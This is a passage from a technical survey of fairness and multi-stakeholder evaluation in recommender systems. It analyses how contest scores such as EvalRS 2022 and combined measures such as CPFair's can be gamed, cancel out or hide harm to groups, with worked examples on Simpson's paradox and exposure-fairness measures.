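| Neural network | 0.2121 | 0.0399 | −0.1424 | 0.3189 | −0.3041 | 0.0138 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.0372 | 0.0025 | −0.0663 | 0.3721 | −0.2948 | 0.0056 |

The neural network did worse than the other model on all five fairness tests and both behavioural tests. Its average score was still more than twice as high, mainly because its hit rate was 0.175 higher. The two models differed by no more than about 0.053 on any other test.

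For the second phase, the organisers rescaled each score with fixed reference points:

scaled score = (score − baseline) / (best − baseline)

The organisers supplied a simple system as the baseline, and "best" meant the best submission from the first phase. They then took a weighted mean, with slightly more weight on fairness and behaviour than on accuracy, and set a minimum hit rate.

Because the reference points were fixed, a weak new entry could not shift the scale. But when the best submission on a test was only slightly ahead of the baseline, the denominator was small, so tiny improvements on that test raised the score a lot. *E Pluribus Unum* (Chia, Attanasio and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' review of the contest, compares hit rate with the fairness test based on listening history. Before any explicit weights were applied, one unit of fairness raised the score as much as 44.4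 units of hit rate. A team that reduced the average gap between groups by 0.001 could therefore lose 0.044 of hit rate, more than the baseline's total of 0.036, without lowering its score.

### How teams won with low hit rates

The second-phase results reflect this exchange rate. *Triplet losses-based matrix factorization for robust recommendations* (Giobergia, 2022) lists the top ten entries, including the baseline, and six of them are shown below.

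| Entry | Score | Hit rate | Fairness by song popularity | Fairness by artist popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.70 | 0.0155 | −0.0020 | −0.0017 |
| 2nd (Park and colleagues) | 1.55 | 0.0161 | −0.0023 | −0.0010 |
| 3rd (Giobergia) | 1.33 | 0.0156 | −0.0044 | −0.0009 |
| 4th | 1.18 | 0.0216 | −0.0032 | −0.0015 |
| 9th | −1.15 | 0.0324 | −0.0220 | −0.0031 |
| Baseline | −1.21 | 0.0363 | −0.0111 | −0.0072 |

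The leading system found the withheld song for about 1.5% of users, with 100 guesses for each. The baseline found it for 3.6% but ranked last of the ten. (The formula would give 0 to a system with exactly the baseline's reference scores, so the organisers presumably took those scores from a different run.) The ninth entry and the baseline had the highest hit rates in the top ten but the two worst results on all five fairness tests. Results on those tests tended to be correlated, so the total could count much the same difference between systems five times, as in the dean's example.

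The winner's experiments show how little hit rate affected the score. In *Diversity enhancement for collaborative filtering recommendation*, Yankai (2022) describes a first version with a hit rate of 0.0330 and a score of −3.75. Yankai then based the recommendations on only eight songs from each user's history, favouring songs that few other people played. The hit rate fell to 0.0154, but the fairness results improved so much that the score rose to 1.40. Reordering the list to improve latent diversity raised it to 1.70. In *Bias mitigation in recommender systems to improve diversity*, another team, Cheng, Kilitçioğlu and Kadıoğlu, report that a standard model had a hit rate of 0.046, higher than any in the top ten, but scored −21.8.

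Park and colleagues recalculated the weights from the published procedure and noticed an "enormous gap" between the weight on artist popularity and the weight on hit rate. They designed their final entry around this gap, filling 98 places in each list with fixed quotas of songs from four artist-popularity groups and adding one song from the least popular tracks. A different model supplied the top song, because "be less wrong" depended only on the first recommendation. Their best first-phase model had a hit rate of 0.2121, about 13 times that of the final entry.

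Part of the gain in fairness came from how the tests measured it. A system that never finds a withheld song has a miss rate of 1 in every group, so it has no gaps between groups and gets a perfect fairness score. Park and colleagues compare two systems whose hit rates differ between groups by 0.01 on average. If one has an overall hit rate of 0.2 and the other 0.02, both get the same fairness score, even though the gap is 5% of the first system's hit rate and 50% of the second's. Park and colleagues suggest dividing the variation between groups by the average hit rate.

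Between their first-phase model and their final entry, the average gap by artist popularity shrank 95%, from 0.0216 to 0.0010. The improvement looks much smaller under a rough version of that correction, which divides the gap by hit rate. The gap then falls from about 10% of hit rate to 6%.

The minimum hit rate was meant to exclude systems that were fair only because they were inaccurate. It turned hit rate into a constraint, which Burke and colleagues list as one way to reduce the number of metrics in an aggregate evaluation. But a team just above the minimum had little reason to aim higher. Chia and colleagues report a median hit rate of 0.0175, with many submissions only slightly above the minimum. They call this unintentional "gaming" and accept that it went against the spirit of the contest.

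### The organisers' revised score

Chia and colleagues regard the scoring as the main weakness of EvalRS 2022. In their view, they had mixed up two questions: how to convert different metrics to a common scale, and how important each metric should be. The first could be answered with data from the submissions, while the second needs a human decision. Their replacement handles the two separately:

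1. Choose one metric as the common unit. Chia and colleagues choose hit rate, because it is familiar and because they think a recommender has to be reasonably accurate before other qualities matter.
2. For each other metric, plot all the submissions on a graph of that metric and hit rate, and keep only those that no other submission dominates on the two.
3. Fit a straight line through the remaining points. For any fairness score, say, the line gives the hit rate that a good system with that score should have.
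4. Choose an importance weight w between 0 and 1 for each other metric. Multiply the system's actual hit rate by 1 − w, and subtract w times the hit rate given by the line.
5. Add up the results for all the other metrics.

Suppose there is one fairness test, and the line gives an expected hit rate of 0.01 plus 8 times the gap between groups.

| System | Hit rate | Gap | Expected hit rate | Score, w = 0.4 | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.6 |
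|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.018 | 0.000 | −0.018 |
| Fair | 0.026 | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.005 |
| Weak | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.090 | −0.006 | −0.020 | −0.034 |

The first two systems are on the line, so they tie when hit rate and fairness are equally important. A lower w favours the accurate system, and a higher w favours the fair one. The weak system, which the accurate one dominates, comes last in every column.

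When Chia and colleagues applied this method to the contest data, the line for fairness by listening history had a slope of −7.9, meaning that among the best submissions, each extra unit of fairness went with a loss of 7.9 units of hit rate. Under the original scoring, that unit was worth 44.4 units of hit rate, or 5.6 times as much, before the explicit weights were applied. Overall, they estimate that the original score gave this one fairness test about 14 times the importance of hit rate, far more than they had intended. They caution that the two scoring methods are too different for an exact comparison.

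The revised score is also less affected by systems like J and K. Since H dominates J and G dominates K, neither J nor K affects the line, and G and H remain tied at equal importance. A system that isn't dominated can still break the tie, even if it comes last. For example, if the evaluator adds a third system that scores 0.05 and 0.71 and uses relevance as the common unit, the slope changes from −1 to about −1.76 and H wins. Chia and colleagues see an advantage in updating the line after each submission, since teams would find it harder to optimize for a line that keeps moving. But a team's score could then change after it had finished its work.

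They acknowledge several limits. A straight line may fit badly if the real relationship is curved. The method compares each metric only with hit rate, so it leaves out how other metrics, such as fairness and diversity, affect each other. With more than two metrics, it may therefore score equally good trade-offs differently. It also needs an initial phase to collect submissions, which a short contest may not have time for.

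Once the lines are fitted, the revised score is still a weighted sum, so a strong result on one test can still make up for a weak result on another. In the organisers' reanalysis, many entries that had missed the minimum hit rate ranked high, so the new score would not necessarily have kept out the inaccurate systems that the threshold was meant to exclude. Hit rate is also counted once for every other metric, so with nine tests and every w at 0.5, a gain in hit rate counts eight times as much as an equivalent gain on any other test. If a single submission leads on both hit rate and another metric, it dominates all the others on that pair, which leaves only one point, too few to fit a line.

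*EvalRS 2023. Well-Rounded Recommender Systems For Real-World Deployments* (2023) describes how EvalRS returned the next year as a workshop with a hackathon. Later studies that use the revised score are hard to find, so there is little evidence of how it would work in a live contest.

A more basic objection is that the slope measures what the submitted systems could achieve, not what listeners or artists would accept. Munda and Nardo's method starts instead from people's judgements about which exchanges are worth making. If engineers found a way to treat little-known artists more fairly with almost no loss in hit rate, the line would become flatter. At the same importance weight, each unit of fairness would then add less to the score, even though fair treatment mattered just as much to the artists as before.

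## Consumer, provider and platform outcomes in fairness studies

Studies of fairness to both consumers and providers often report a separate score for each side. Readers can then see which side gained or lost from a change, and compare that with what a combined score would have shown.

In *CPFair*, Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo (2022) built a re-ranker, a program that reorders the output of an existing recommender, and tested whether it could make the lists fairer to consumers and providers at once. Of 120 papers on fairness in recommendation that they collected, about 49% dealt with consumers, 42% with providers and fewer than 10% with both.

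### CPFair's two gaps

Naghiaei and colleagues call the 5% of users with the most recorded interactions "active" and the rest "inactive". They call the 20% of items with the most interactions "popular" and the rest "long-tail". They then define two gaps:

DCF = mean NDCG of active users − mean NDCG of inactive users

DPF = exposure of popular items − exposure of long-tail items

Exposure here is a group's share of all recommended slots, whatever their position. If popular items fill 83% of the slots and long-tail items 17%, DPF is 0.66. A gap of zero means parity between the two groups. The combined score is a weighted sum, and the lowest value counts as the fairest:

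mCPF(w) = w × DPF + (1 − w) × DCF

Naghiaei and colleagues tested four recommendation models on eight datasets, covering subjects including films, music, books and online shopping. They ran each model on each dataset in four versions, making 128 tests: without re-ranking, with a penalty on the consumer gap, with a penalty on the provider gap, and with both penalties. They give full results for two datasets, Epinion (product reviews) and Gowalla (places that people visited). The table shows averages over the four models.

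| Dataset | Re-ranking | NDCG | DCF | DPF | Average of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epinion | None | 0.0362 | 0.3797 | 0.8404 | 0.610 |
| Epinion | Consumer only | 0.0368 | 0.3439 | 0.8382 | 0.591 |
| Epinion | Provider only | 0.0356 | 0.3877 | 0.7135 | 0.551 |
| Epinion | Both | 0.0360 | 0.3535 | 0.7115 | 0.532 |
| Gowalla | None | 0.0525 | 0.2205 | 0.4576 | 0.339 |
| Gowalla | Consumer only | 0.0557 | 0.1671 | 0.4553 | 0.311 |
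| Gowalla | Provider only | 0.0510 | 0.2273 | 0.2752 | 0.251 |
| Gowalla | Both | 0.0539 | 0.1549 | 0.2686 | 0.212 |

(The last column averages the two gaps directly, because the mCPF values printed in the paper do not match its formula.)

Consumer-only re-ranking narrowed the consumer gap by 9% on Epinion and 24% on Gowalla but barely changed the provider gap. Active users got worse recommendations under all four models, but mean NDCG rose because inactive users, 95% of the total, got better ones.

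Provider-only re-ranking narrowed the provider gap by 15% and 40%, but the consumer gap widened by 2% to 3%, and NDCG fell by about the same proportion. The average of the gaps still fell, so someone who saw only the average would think that re-ranking had made the recommendations fairer for both consumers and providers.

The conflict is clearest on Epinion with Poisson factorisation, one of the older models. Provider-only re-ranking raised the long-tail share of slots from 17% to 38%, but the consumer gap grew from 0.432 to 0.460 and NDCG fell by 5%. The average of the gaps still improved by 37%.

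Naghiaei and colleagues conclude that provider-only re-ranking tends to harm consumer fairness more than consumer-only re-ranking harms provider fairness, but their evidence is modest. They report that provider-only re-ranking moved the average consumer gap across all eight datasets from 0.3280 to 0.3234. They call this a worsening, but by their own definition a smaller gap is fairer. The loss of accuracy is more consistent, with the average across the same datasets falling from 0.2832 to 0.2756.

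### How opposite gaps cancel out

Naghiaei and colleagues kept the signs of the gaps because a sign shows which group is ahead. The signs are useful when the gaps appear separately but cause a problem when the gaps are added. The example below uses four invented systems and equal weights.

| DCF | DPF | mCPF(0.5) | Average size of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
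| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The third system favours active users and long-tail items by wide margins, yet it scores the same as a system with no gaps. The fourth scores better than a system with no gaps. This goes beyond ordinary compensation because two bad results offset each other.

Other weights don't solve the problem. If DCF and DPF have opposite signs, mCPF is zero when

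w = DCF / (DCF − DPF)

For gaps of 0.20 and −0.05, that weight is 0.8. The re-ranker has the same flaw as the score. It subtracts the signed gaps from the total predicted relevance, so its objective increases as a gap falls further below zero.

The published results include negative gaps. On Gowalla, DPF is negative in 4 of the 16 rows, all for versions with a provider penalty. Weighted matrix factorisation (WMF), another of the older models, had a DCF of 0.254 and a DPF of 0.155 without re-ranking, and 0.179 and −0.059 with both penalties. The signed average fell by 71%, from 0.205 to 0.060, but the average size of the gaps fell by only 42%, to 0.119. With a weight of 0.75 on the provider gap, the signed average for WMF with both penalties would have been almost exactly zero.

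Signs also affect the Gowalla averages in the first table. Re-ranking for both sides looks slightly fairer to providers than re-ranking for providers alone when measured by signed DPF (0.269 against 0.275), but slightly less fair when measured by the size of the gaps (0.310 against 0.304). The signs of DCF are unreliable as well. In two Gowalla rows where inactive users had the higher NDCG, the paper prints a positive DCF that should be negative.

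The problem is much more common in a follow-up study, *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization* (Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo, 2024). In its detailed results for LastFM, a music dataset, the two gaps had opposite signs in 14 of the 16 rows when users were grouped by activity.

Before re-ranking, WMF gave long-tail songs 55% of the slots on LastFM, and DPF was −0.110. Re-ranking for both consumer and provider fairness raised their share to 67% and moved DPF to −0.344, while NDCG fell from 0.0319 to 0.0299. Rahmani and colleagues report this as a 265% improvement in mCPF, although their target was parity between the groups and the provider gap had tripled.

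Whether that was unfair depends on which standard of fairness one accepts, and the score of −0.166 doesn't show this. Popular songs are only 20% of the catalogue, so even with 33% of the slots, the average popular song got about twice the exposure of the average long-tail song. By a standard of equal exposure per song, the change was an improvement.

In another LastFM test, Rahmani and colleagues compared "mainstream" users, the 20% with the most popular items in their histories, with everyone else. For one neural network, re-ranking for both sides cut mainstream users' NDCG from 0.0779 to 0.0106 and reversed both gaps. The reported improvement was 149%, which should be impossible for a measure whose best value is zero. An improvement above 100% is therefore a useful warning that a system has overshot.

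Taking absolute values before adding would stop the cancellation:

w × |DPF| + (1 − w) × |DCF|

The result would still let a good outcome on one measure offset a poor outcome on another. It would also no longer show which group was ahead, so evaluators would have to report the signed gaps alongside it.

The two papers also put the consumer gap on different scales. The DCF values printed in 2022 match the difference between the two groups' NDCG scores divided by the sum of those scores, while the 2024 values are plain differences. The underlying results for the neural network NeuMF on Epinion are identical in both papers, but the choice of scale changes which version looks fairer.

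| Re-ranking of NeuMF | DPF | DCF, 2022 | Average, 2022 | DCF, 2024 | Average, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer only | 0.9826 | 0.2726 | 0.628 | 0.0330 | 0.508 |
| Provider only | 0.9698 | 0.3297 | 0.650 | 0.0420 | 0.506 |

Consumer-only re-ranking has the lower average on the 2022 scale, but provider-only re-ranking does on the 2024 scale because the consumer gaps there are too small to affect the average much.

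### TriRec's scores for users, items and the platform

*Breaking User-Centric Agency* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TriRec, a more recent system with scores for three parties. In the first stage, a language model writes a short promotion for each candidate item, tailored to the user who will see it, and then scores in a separate call how well the item suits that user. In the second stage, a re-ranker fills the list from the top down, picking the item with the best combination of relevance, predicted clicks and exposure fairness for each position.

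Gong and colleagues measure three main outcomes:

- **Users:** NDCG over the top five items.
- **Items:** expected item utility, which multiplies an item's position weight by the predicted probability of a click.
- **Platform:** distributional group unfairness (DGU). It divides items into eight groups by their exposure in the training data and compares each group's share of the new recommendations with its past share. DGU is half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 is the best score and gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel.

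The third outcome measures how exposure is divided among items, not revenue or customer retention, so it is a platform score only in the sense that the platform controls it. Its target is the past distribution, so a system can get a perfect score by reproducing an old bias towards popular items, a limitation that Gong and colleagues acknowledge.

TriRec was tested on four datasets with 2,000 users each. Each user's ten candidate items were the last item the user had chosen and nine plausible alternatives. For each dataset, the table compares TriRec with whichever of six other systems had the highest NDCG. Each cell gives the other system's score first and TriRec's second.

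| Dataset | Other system | NDCG | Item utility | DGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDs & Vinyl | MACRec | 0.486, 0.499 | 0.590, 0.595 | 0.163, 0.159 |
| Movies & TV | Rec4AgentVerse | 0.448, 0.501 | 0.553, 0.609 | 0.248, 0.226 |
| Goodreads Young Adult | MACRec | 0.543, 0.635 | 0.628, 0.694 | 0.557, 0.507 |
| Steam Games | LTP-MMF | 0.444, 0.477 | 0.568, 0.587 | 0.434, 0.359 |

TriRec did better on all three outcomes each time, although its small lead in NDCG on CDs & Vinyl could be due to chance (p = 0.125). SCRUF-D, a re-ranker that arbitrates between several fairness goals, was fairer on that dataset, with a DGU of 0.151, but its NDCG was only 0.258.

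The item-utility results need some caution because TriRec's re-ranker optimises the same click prediction that the measure uses. Gong and colleagues therefore checked how much the re-ranker changed the share of top positions given to items with no exposure in the training data. It raised the share by 1.40 percentage points on CDs & Vinyl and 1.28 on Movies & TV, but by only 0.10 on Goodreads. On Steam Games it lowered the share by 0.16, even though TriRec had the highest item utility of all the systems on that dataset.

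One of TriRec's settings determines how much relevance counts near the top of the list. On CDs & Vinyl, raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased NDCG from 0.434 to 0.499, and DGU from 0.105 to 0.159. NDCG and 1 − DGU both run from 0 to 1, so an evaluator could average them with equal weights. The average would hardly change, rising from 0.665 to 0.670. Separately, the scores show a 15% gain in NDCG and a 51% increase in unfairness. (Item utility has no stated maximum, so this average omits it.)

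Gong and colleagues also used separate scores to distinguish the effects of generic and personalised promotions. They gave the ranker raw item data, a generic promotion or a personalised one, with 50 candidates per user. When the correct item had no past exposure, generic promotions raised NDCG from 0.190 to 0.242. Personalising them added another 0.012, which was not statistically significant. The share of top-ten exposure that went to items with no past exposure rose from 5.68% to 7.62% with generic promotions and to 8.16% with personalised ones. Generic promotions therefore helped both users and new items, while personalising them further increased new items' exposure without clearly improving accuracy for users.

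### Who gains from portable profiles

A platform can also change outcomes by letting people choose their recommender. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (Buhayh, Canel and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with two recommenders. One covered every genre and the other specialised in a niche genre (romance for films, paranormal fantasy for books and platform games for video games). Simulated consumers started with the general recommender and could switch if they were getting poor recommendations.

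The simulation compared four rules for what happens to a consumer's click history after a switch:

- **Kept:** the old recommender keeps the history, and the new one cannot see it.
- **Deleted:** nobody keeps it.
- **Moved:** it goes to the new recommender, and the old one loses it.
- **Shared:** both recommenders can use it.

Buhayh and colleagues tested 36 scenarios across three datasets and three recommendation algorithms. They ran each scenario five times and compared it with a market that had only the general recommender. Consumer utility measures how well the recommendations match a person's favourite genres, and provider utility is the number of clicks on a provider's items.

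Niche consumers gained in 35 of the 36 scenarios, and other consumers in only 7. Niche providers gained in 23, and other providers in 2. The table shows four of the scenarios. BPR and ItemKNN are two of the algorithms.

| Scenario | Niche consumers | Other consumers | Niche providers | Other providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games, BPR, moved | +30.2% | +3.9% | +106.7% | +2.9% |
| Films, BPR, shared | +11.0% | +1.6% | −63.2% | −21.8% |
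| Video games, ItemKNN, deleted | +192.2% | −17.5% | +166.7% | −4.9% |
| Films, ItemKNN, shared | +7.1% | −4.8% | +356.9% | −31.9% |

All four groups gained only in the first row's scenario. In the second, both consumer groups gained and both provider groups lost, so researchers who measured only consumer outcomes would have considered it a success. In the third and fourth, niche consumers and niche providers gained, while the other two groups lost.

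These numbers don't support a single score for the whole market. Consumer utilities range from about 0.1 to 0.3, and provider utilities from about 1 to 14 clicks, so clicks would dominate a plain average. Averaging percentage changes would remove the difference in units but give a group with a low starting point a large influence on the result.

Provider utilities do share a unit, so an evaluator could combine the two provider groups. In the fourth scenario, niche providers went from 3.05 to 13.93 clicks each and other providers from 6.98 to 4.76. With equal weight for each group, the average rose by 86%. With equal weight for each provider, it fell by 30%, because only 18 of the 1,950 film providers were niche.

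The separate results also contradicted Buhayh and colleagues' expectation that niche consumers would do worse if they could not take their history with them. These consumers generally gained most when the history was kept or deleted. Buhayh and colleagues suggest that many people tried the niche recommender without having much interest in its genre, and that their imported histories made its recommendations less focused. No rule was consistently best for providers.

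The simulated consumers clicked based only on genre preferences, so these effects may differ in size in real markets. The 3% to 4% gains for the other groups in the first row are also small for an average of five runs. The simulation does not measure what the platform or the companies behind the recommenders earned, which Buhayh and colleagues leave to future work.

### When several sides gain

One side can gain without another losing. With both penalties, CPFair raised NeuMF's NDCG on Epinion from 0.0447 to 0.0455, cut the consumer gap from 0.326 to 0.261, and cut the provider gap from 0.983 to 0.970. Joint gains like this are possible when the original system is not on the Pareto frontier.

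Adding TriRec's re-ranking stage on CDs & Vinyl raised NDCG from 0.468 to 0.499 and item utility from 0.582 to 0.595, and lowered DGU from 0.166 to 0.159. Gong and colleagues write that giving predicted clicks more influence in that stage improved all three outcomes, but their evidence is inconsistent because, in a separate test, removing predicted clicks altogether gave a DGU of 0.154, slightly fairer than the full system.

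Consumer and provider fairness can also improve together while accuracy falls. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation*, trained recommenders on accuracy and both kinds of fairness, automatically adjusting the weight of each objective during training. They tested three models on three datasets, with lists of 10 and 20 items. In all 18 comparisons, differences between groups of consumers and between groups of items shrank, and NDCG fell by 0.5% to 8.8%.

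On a small film dataset, for example, their method reduced one model's consumer disparity by 27% and its item disparity by 32%, but lowered NDCG by 4.6%. In the same test, FairRec, an earlier method designed to be fair to both sides, reduced the item disparity by 23% but slightly increased the consumer disparity. FairRec uses a different definition of consumer fairness, so it was not designed to reduce the disparity measured here. Still, the result shows why evaluators should check both sides even when a method is meant to serve both.

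The effect of provider fairness on consumers can also depend on the length of the list. *Equity by Design?* (2026) reports that guaranteeing providers a minimum exposure had almost no effect on consumers when each person received one recommendation. With several recommendations per person, the guarantee forced the system to go beyond people's top choices, and the loss of relevance added up over the list. A music platform that tested the guarantee on a single recommended song could therefore miss the harm to listeners in a playlist of twenty.

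## How averages over users and items hide harm to groups

Separate scores for consumers and providers can still hide harm, because each score is usually an average over many people or items. Suppose a streaming service replaces its recommender. NDCG rises by 0.02 for 90% of listeners and falls by 0.10 for the other 10%. The change in the mean is

0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.008

An evaluator who reports only mean NDCG would record an improvement even if one listener in ten lost five times as much as each of the others gained.

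A mean over users weights each group by its share of the users. With shares of 90% and 10%, a gain for the majority offsets a loss up to nine times as large for the minority. If the minority were only 1% of users, their NDCG could fall from 1 to 0 and the mean would still rise by 0.0098 if the majority's NDCG rose by 0.02. The weights depend on who happens to be in the test data, not on a judgement about whose experience matters more.

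Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, argues that an evaluator who averages over users adopts a utilitarian position, usually without saying so. Scores of 1, 0 and 0 for three users have a higher mean than 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, even though two of the three users get nothing. Diaz suggests also comparing systems by their worst-served users. A plain minimum rarely separates systems, because most of them fail at least one user completely. In one 2021 search contest, 83% of the entries tied on it. Diaz therefore uses "leximin", which compares two systems' lowest scores, then their second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. Under leximin, many systems on several datasets kept roughly the same rank, but one fell from 6th to 36th and another rose from 31st to 9th. However, a single user can decide the result.

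### When Simpson's paradox can occur

Simpson's paradox is a different problem. It occurs when a comparison goes one way within every group and the opposite way in the combined data. This can't happen to a mean over users if both systems face the same users. Let p be a group's share of the users, and let a and b be its mean scores under systems A and B. With k groups, the difference between the overall means is

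M(A) − M(B) = p1(a1 − b1) + ... + pk(ak − bk)

The mean can hide one group's loss behind another group's gain. But if A is worse for every group, every term is negative, and so is the total.

A full reversal can happen only if the recommenders being compared are tested on different mixes of users. Suppose the streaming service has tested its new recommender mainly on new listeners, who are harder to please because the service knows little about them.

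| Recommender | Success rate, regular listeners | Success rate, new listeners | Regulars' share of its traffic | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.60 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.28 |
| Old | 0.55 | 0.15 | 80% | 0.47 |

The new recommender is better for both groups but looks much worse overall. If each recommender had served equal numbers of regular and new listeners, the new recommender's overall rate would have been 0.40 and the old one's 0.35.

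Live traffic can produce such differences even in a planned experiment. *Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025) describes an online test of a new ad-recommendation algorithm in which people who rarely respond to ads were more likely to be in the new algorithm's group. Average response rates in the two groups were similar (p = 0.154), but the new algorithm did better once the analysts compared similar people. In a marketing test described in *Best of Three Worlds* (2024), software kept moving traffic towards the message that seemed to be performing better. Message B had the higher average on most days, but message A had the higher running average because the split of traffic between them changed from day to day.

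The paradox can also affect comparisons between groups of items, as in provider fairness. *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (Prost, Packer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two groups of posts, Orange and Blue, and two users of a social network, one frequent and one casual. For each user, the relevant Orange posts rank below the relevant Blue ones, but across both users Orange posts have the better average position, 4.3 against 4.7. This happens because the recommender works better for the frequent user, and Blue posts are more often relevant to the casual user.

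Prost and colleagues found a similar conflict in a working recommender. For some requests, the system moved a randomly chosen item close to the top of the list. They kept the cases where the user was satisfied with that item and estimated how much exposure it would have had in its original position. On average, relevant items from one group of providers had less exposure than those from the other group, but they had more after the data were reweighted to give both groups the same mix of users. Prost and colleagues did not publish the size of either difference.

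Both comparisons are useful. An artist whose fans are mostly casual listeners gets less exposure if the service recommends poorly to casual listeners, and a comparison within each user's list wouldn't show that. Competition also reduces an artist's exposure when the same listeners would enjoy many other artists. But the service can't tell from the combined figure alone whether to change how it ranks the artist's songs or how well it serves those listeners.

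Researchers sometimes use the term "Simpson's paradox" for weaker effects. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) compared the NDCG of two models on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings.

| Films | Share of test ratings | BPR | WMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 most popular | 1% | 0.695 | 0.418 |
| The other 3,445 | 99% | 0.339 | 0.350 |
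| All | 100% | 0.373 | 0.369 |

BPR wins overall and on the four popular films, so this isn't a full reversal. It does show that four films can decide which model looks better. When Jadidinejad and colleagues weighted the two sets of films by their share of the ratings, WMF won by 0.351 to 0.344. (The overall scores differ from these because NDCG comes from each user's whole list. The rule against reversals assumes that every user belongs to one group, so it does not cover a split of the items in a user's list.)

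They found the same pattern on a music dataset, where one model won overall because of five popular songs. Some users of that service had also rated songs chosen at random, which removes the influence of what the service had shown them. The other model won on those ratings, by 0.172 to 0.169.

### Six measures of exposure fairness

An evaluator can choose whether to average before or after measuring unfairness, and the choice affects which harms remain visible. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, define six measures that differ in this respect. Each starts with the error for user i and item j:

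eij = actual exposure − target exposure

Exposure here is the probability that the user sees the item. The individual-to-individual measure, II-F, squares every error and then averages over all n users and m items:

II-F = (1 / nm) Σi Σj (eij)²

The group-to-group measure, GG-F, first averages the errors for each pairing of a user group U with an item group D. It then squares those averages and takes their mean over all g user groups and h item groups:

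GG-F = (1 / gh) ΣU ΣD (average of eij for users in U and items in D)²

Wu and colleagues also allow evaluators to give more weight to frequent users or popular items, but the formulas here use equal weights. The other four measures follow the same pattern at different levels. Wu and colleagues use the example of a site that recommends jobs to explain them.

| Measure | Users | Items | Example of a problem |
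|---|---|---|---|
| II-F | Individuals | Individuals | A candidate never sees a suitable job |
| IG-F | Individuals | Groups | A candidate sees only low-paid jobs |
| GI-F | Groups | Individuals | Women rarely see one particular job |
| GG-F | Groups | Groups | Women see mostly low-paid jobs |
| AI-F | All together | Individuals | Hardly anyone sees one particular job |
| AG-F | All together | Groups | Hardly anyone sees jobs at minority-owned firms |

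Wu and colleagues give a toy example with four candidates, two men and two women, and four jobs, two with high pay (H1 and H2) and two with low pay (L1 and L2). Every candidate is qualified for every job. The site shows one job at a time, so the ideal exposure of each job to each candidate is 0.25. They describe six systems that have comparable II-F scores but differ on the other measures. The table reproduces those patterns under the assumption that each candidate sees only two jobs, each half the time. Lower scores are fairer.

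| What candidates see | II-F | IG-F | GI-F | GG-F | AI-F | AG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In each gender, one person sees H1 and L1, the other H2 and L2 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In each gender, one person sees H1 and H2, the other L1 and L2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Men see H1 and L1, women see H2 and L2 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone sees H1 and L1 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
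| Men see H1 and H2, women see L1 and L2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone sees H1 and H2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

All the errors are either 0.25 or −0.25, so II-F is the same in every row. It doesn't distinguish a site that keeps women away from high-paid jobs from one that treats men and women alike.

When women see only low-paid jobs, AI-F and AG-F are both 0, because all four jobs get the same total exposure. The Gini index of exposure would also be 0. An evaluator who measured only how exposure is divided among employers would conclude that the site was perfectly fair.

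The group measures, in contrast, can hide harm to individuals. In the first row, all five measures other than II-F are 0, yet every candidate misses half of the jobs they are qualified for. One man has an error of 0.25 for H1 and the other has −0.25, so their errors cancel when averaged over the group. II-F squares the errors before averaging, so they can't cancel. If II-F is exactly 0, every error is 0 and so are the other five measures, but a GG-F of 0 does not rule out errors for individuals.

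II-F and GG-F can also rank two systems in opposite orders. Suppose a job site shows men each high-paid job with a probability of 0.35 and each low-paid job with a probability of 0.15, and does the reverse for women. All the errors are then 0.10 in size, so II-F and GG-F are both 0.01. This site is much fairer than the one in the first row by II-F (0.01 against 0.0625) but less fair by GG-F (0.01 against 0).

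Averaging over individuals can also hide harm to a group because the group is small. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates get the ideal exposure and the other ten see only the two low-paid jobs. II-F is only 0.00625, because the average includes the 90 candidates with no errors. If the evaluator treats the ten as a separate group, GG-F is 0.03125, five times as high, because it gives both groups the same weight. GG-F shows the harm more clearly only if the evaluator has defined that group.

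Wu and colleagues tested 15 recommendation models on MovieLens, each at seven levels of randomness, to see how often the measures disagree in practice. Rankings by II-F generally correlated weakly with rankings by the other measures. GG-F and AG-F agreed closely, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the small number of user groups, since they divided users only by gender or age. They recommend using the measures together.

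### Reporting how outcomes are distributed

Evaluators can also show how outcomes vary among people. In *Beyond Personalization*, Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019) suggested reporting the mean, variance and skewness of each stakeholder's utility, partly because the average for providers can look good even when some get too little to stay.

Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. A negative value usually means that a few results are far below the rest. The table gives the three statistics for the change in NDCG described at the start of this section and for an invented alternative.

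| Change in NDCG | Mean | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% gain 0.02, 10% lose 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.0013 | −2.67 |
| 10% gain 0.116, 90% lose 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.0013 | 2.67 |

Two distributions of gains and losses can have the same mean and variance even though a small group loses a lot in one and most people lose a little in the other. Skewness distinguishes them but doesn't show who loses, so an evaluator still has to check whether the people harmed have anything in common.

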